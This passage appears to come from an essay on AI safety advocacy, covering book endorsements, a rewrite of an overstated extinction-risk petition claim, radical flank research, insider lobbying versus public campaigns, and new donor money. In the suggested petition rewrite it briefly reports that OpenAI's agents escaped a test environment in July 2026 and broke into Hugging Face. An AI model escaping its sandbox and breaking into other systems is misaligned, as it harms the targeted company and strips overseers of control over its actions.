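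Soares and Yudkowsky asked seven national security professionals to endorse *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Five praised the book strongly, one gave qualified praise, and one had no time. This suggests that such people will take blunt warnings seriously, although Soares and Yudkowsky chose whom to ask. Most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book privately would not do so in public.

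An outside messenger adds the most credibility when they have formed their own view. A retired general's support is better evidence if he has studied the arguments and disagrees with some of them than if he reads a campaign's script. A campaign should therefore disclose any payment or training and let messengers give their own estimates of the risk, even if these are lower than its own.

### An overstated claim, rewritten

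The American environmental group Food & Water Watch supports Sanders and Casar's bill. In its petition *Congress*, the group claims that top AI scientists are "saying AI has a greater than 10% chance of wiping out humanity".

Some scientists do say this. Hubinger wrote that he "personally" thought the chance was greater than 10% within the next decade, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. But the petition drops the word "personally" and the period, so one scientist's opinion could pass for an agreed measurement. It also doesn't mention that other forecasters give far lower figures. A better version would be:

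> Nobody can measure the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and experts disagree about it. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Forecasters with good records on ordinary events have put the chance of extinction by 2100 below 1%. But companies already have trouble containing their AI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face. We think nobody should build superintelligence until there is good reason to believe people can control it. We hope you will ask your representative to co-sponsor H.R. 10538, which would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development.

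The rewritten claim gives a sceptic a survey to look up, an opposing estimate and an incident that the victim can confirm. It also separates what happened from what Food & Water Watch thinks should follow. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely might still support the bill because of the break-in.

The new version is much longer, and its opposing estimate may make it less persuasive at first, as AI Impacts found when it showed people counterarguments. A poster could use one honest sentence: "Over half of AI researchers surveyed in 2024 saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a comparable loss of power." Nobody has tested these versions against the original, but their main advantage is that opponents who check them will find nothing to expose.

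### The radical flank effect

A radical flank is the most extreme part of a movement, in its demands or its tactics. It has a positive effect if it makes moderates seem reasonable by comparison, or makes officials want to work with the moderates before things get worse. It has a negative effect if people judge the whole movement by its extremists.

Stop AI's methods make it a radical flank. Its members have blocked the entrances to OpenAI's offices, and they explain why in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*. They planned to argue in court that they had broken the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm, a defence that climate activists have tried with mixed results. They also hoped to show other worried people that they could act too. As evidence of public support, they cite a 2023 poll in which 63% of Americans said that regulators should actively prevent superintelligent AI, though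 support for regulation does not imply support for blockades.

Most research on radical flanks concerns other movements. The sociologist Herbert Haines studied the finances of American civil rights organisations from 1957 to 1970 and found that moderate groups received more money from white donors as radical groups became more active. His study can't fully separate the radicals' influence from other changes in those years. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg avoided this problem in 2022 with experiments on animal rights and climate campaigns. Participants supported a moderate group more when they also read about one that used radical tactics, but a radical agenda did not have this effect.

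A real protest provides similar evidence. In 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same people before and after, and found that those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. Violence does not seem to help in the same way. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock compared 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns, most of them against governments or foreign occupiers, and found no benefit from an armed group fighting for the same cause at the same time. Fewer people joined the nonviolent campaign when there was one, which lowered the campaign's chance of success.

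These results may not apply to AI. Most people in Britain had heard of Friends of the Earth long before the motorway protests, whereas few Americans could name a moderate AI safety group. If the first group they hear of is one that blockades buildings, they have no moderate group to compare it with. More support for a moderate group also does not necessarily lead to new laws. Officials already call people with very different views "doomers", so a violent act like the attack on Sam Altman's home could damage all of them.

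MIRI makes radical demands but does not use radical methods. It hopes to "shatter" the Overton window, the range of ideas people consider acceptable to discuss. The 2022 experiments give it little reason to expect its demands to make moderates more popular, but the experiments did not test whether a radical demand makes a subject easier to raise, which is closer to what MIRI wants.

### Insiders, the public and new money

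For years, safety advocates preferred to work quietly with researchers, executives and officials because they feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. The fear had some basis, since Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. Leicht still favours an inside strategy. He thinks the movement's best assets are its expert credibility and the public's general support for regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could lose both.

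Lobbying insiders can be very efficient. ControlAI needed about two meetings for each new signature, while it estimates that more than 10,000 emails from British supporters led directly to only five or ten signatures. But the emails cost ControlAI little, and García Martínez says they also made MPs more aware of the issue before their meetings with her.

But ControlAI mostly meets backbenchers, while ministers decide which government bills go forward. British records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 list at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry or pro-AI organisations, and about one with ControlAI. In the United States, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, according to a post that García Martínez quotes. Safety groups are unlikely to win by having more meetings than industry.

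AI safety advocates could get more voters on their side. McCoy argues that Congress is bound to deal with AI, and that the groups with organised supporters will shape the law. Friends of the Earth's campaign for a British climate law is a good precedent. It got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs and worked with more than 100 organisations, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act three and a half years after the launch. But most people in Britain already accepted that climate change was real. Public support also doesn't automatically reach legislators. In 2023 and 2024 Greenpeace collected over 223,000 pledges from voters to back climate action, but its supporters sent candidates only about 10,000 emails.

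Whether to rely on private meetings or campaign publicly depends on the policy sought. A rule requiring companies to report AI incidents needs a few well-informed legislators and little public attention, and the lack of attention also makes a partisan fight less likely. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would need support from voters in many countries and would have to outlast changes of government, so campaigners who want one can't rely on private meetings alone.

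Leicht expects many AI company employees to become rich when their companies go public, and some of them will want to spend the money on AI policy. Few safety groups in Washington have the lobbyists and political committees to use it, and he thinks those few largely follow the same strategy of opposing early compromises and protecting the alliance that defends state laws. He fears that if they get most of the money, politicians who care about safety but disagree with them will find no allies. Donors who dislike their tactics may not give at all, and a single conspicuous network would be easy for opponents to attack.

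Leicht wants donors to support new groups with different positions, so that one mistaken strategy doesn't ruin the whole cause. He admits to some bias, because he liked the draft law that the existing groups opposed. But more groups would add little variety if the same few hundred people from the same companies paid for all of them. A union or church that took their money could hire more staff but would find it harder to persuade people that its concern about AI was its own.
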